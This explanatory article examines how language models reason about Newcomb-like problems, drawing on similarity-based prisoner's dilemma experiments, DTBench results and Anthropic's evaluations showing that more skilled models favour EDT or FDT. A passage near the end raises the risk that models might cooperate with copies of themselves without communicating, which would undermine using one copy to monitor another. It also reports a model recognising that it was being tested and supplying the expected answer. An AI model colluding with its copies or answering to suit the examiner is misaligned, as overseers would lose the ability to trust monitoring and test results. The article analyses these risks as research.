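The reasoning also suggests that the models cooperated for selfish reasons. Another language model searched it for 17 kinds of justification and found that the models considered their own payoff at every level of similarity but rarely mentioned the players' total payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't influence, so it defected even at 100% similarity. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model gives an answer, so changing the evidence is a better test.

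Kundu and colleagues varied where the similarity score supposedly came from. The source should matter a great deal to an EDT agent, because a score is relevant only if it is evidence of what the opponent will do. Yet it made little difference whether the score came from moral dilemmas, personality tests or exam questions. When the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described differences instead of similarities.

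Claude Haiku 4.5's reversal above 80% also disappeared once the instructions gave a source for the score. These results make it doubtful that the models were carefully weighing evidence about their opponents. Some may have taken any mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate.

The choice of measure also affected how much the models cooperated. When the researchers calculated real scores from how often two models agreed on difficult exam questions, the models defected almost every time. When the scores were based on agreement about moral questions, the models gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added to their payoffs.

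### Skill at applying a rule and preference for it

A model's choice may reflect its preferences or a misunderstanding of the problem. DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024, has separate questions for testing understanding and preferences. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 test skill and have correct answers. Some are about what CDT would recommend in a given situation, which even a committed supporter of EDT should be able to answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the skill questions. The other 130 questions are about what the agent should do and have no agreed answer.

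Oesterheld and colleagues found that more skilled models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. As Kundu and colleagues note, Anthropic reported the same pattern in 2026 in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test with newer models, including Mythos 5, and found the pattern again. It also found that when a model used more computation on its answers, its skill and its agreement with EDT increased.

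Newer models might favour EDT because they have read more in its favour, rather than because they are more skilled, but that can't explain why the same model agrees with EDT more when it thinks for longer. However, a model that thinks for longer also has more opportunity to remember what people have written about a problem, or to work out which answer the examiner wants.

"Favours EDT" may also be the wrong description, because DTBench scores answers only for agreement with EDT and CDT, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of the questions. At its highest effort setting, Mythos 5 named FDT in most of its transcripts. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and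 it chose FDT's answer in 10. The model therefore followed FDT in 100 of the 102 cases, but only by its own account of what FDT recommends, since no expert had labelled the questions with FDT's answers.

One of those cases is a version of XOR blackmail in which paying costs $100 million and a scandal costs $150 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend. However, in its reasoning it also identified the problem as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and concluded that this was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer. The refusal therefore shows familiarity with the literature, but not necessarily agreement with it.

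Researchers will soon find it hard to learn more from the correlation between skill and preference. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the skill questions correctly. Better models can hardly improve on that, so researchers will need a harder skill test to tell whether any further change in preferences accompanies greater skill.

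What a model recommends can also differ from what it does. DTBench records models' opinions about what someone should do. Kundu and colleagues recorded moves, but in games where only points were at stake. A model might recommend cooperating with a copy of itself and still defect when it has a task to complete. Anthropic is interested in these preferences because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. To assess that risk, tests of how models behave while monitoring each other would be more informative than their opinions about Newcomb-like problems.

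### Behaviour and the choice between rules

Supporters of each rule can explain all of these results without changing their minds. A two-boxer will say that 42.9% of the people who faced a supposed AI predictor gave up a dollar for nothing. A one-boxer can agree, because the predictor was fake, but add that leaving the dollar would have been sensible if the predictor had been accurate enough. A causal theorist can say that the reward learner correctly discovered that two-boxing adds $1 whatever the predictor expects, while a policy theorist can say that it failed to discover a policy worth $10.

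The correlation between skill and preference is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems, even though people often give more weight to the opinions of those who understand a subject well. If many models had worked out the problem independently and the most skilled had converged on FDT, that would be some reason to take FDT more seriously. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including papers that defend FDT, so their agreement partly reflects those papers. Philosophers who understand both EDT and CDT well have also disagreed for decades, so skill at applying the rules evidently doesn't determine which one a person prefers. A new argument from a model would be more useful than its preference, because people could judge the argument for themselves.
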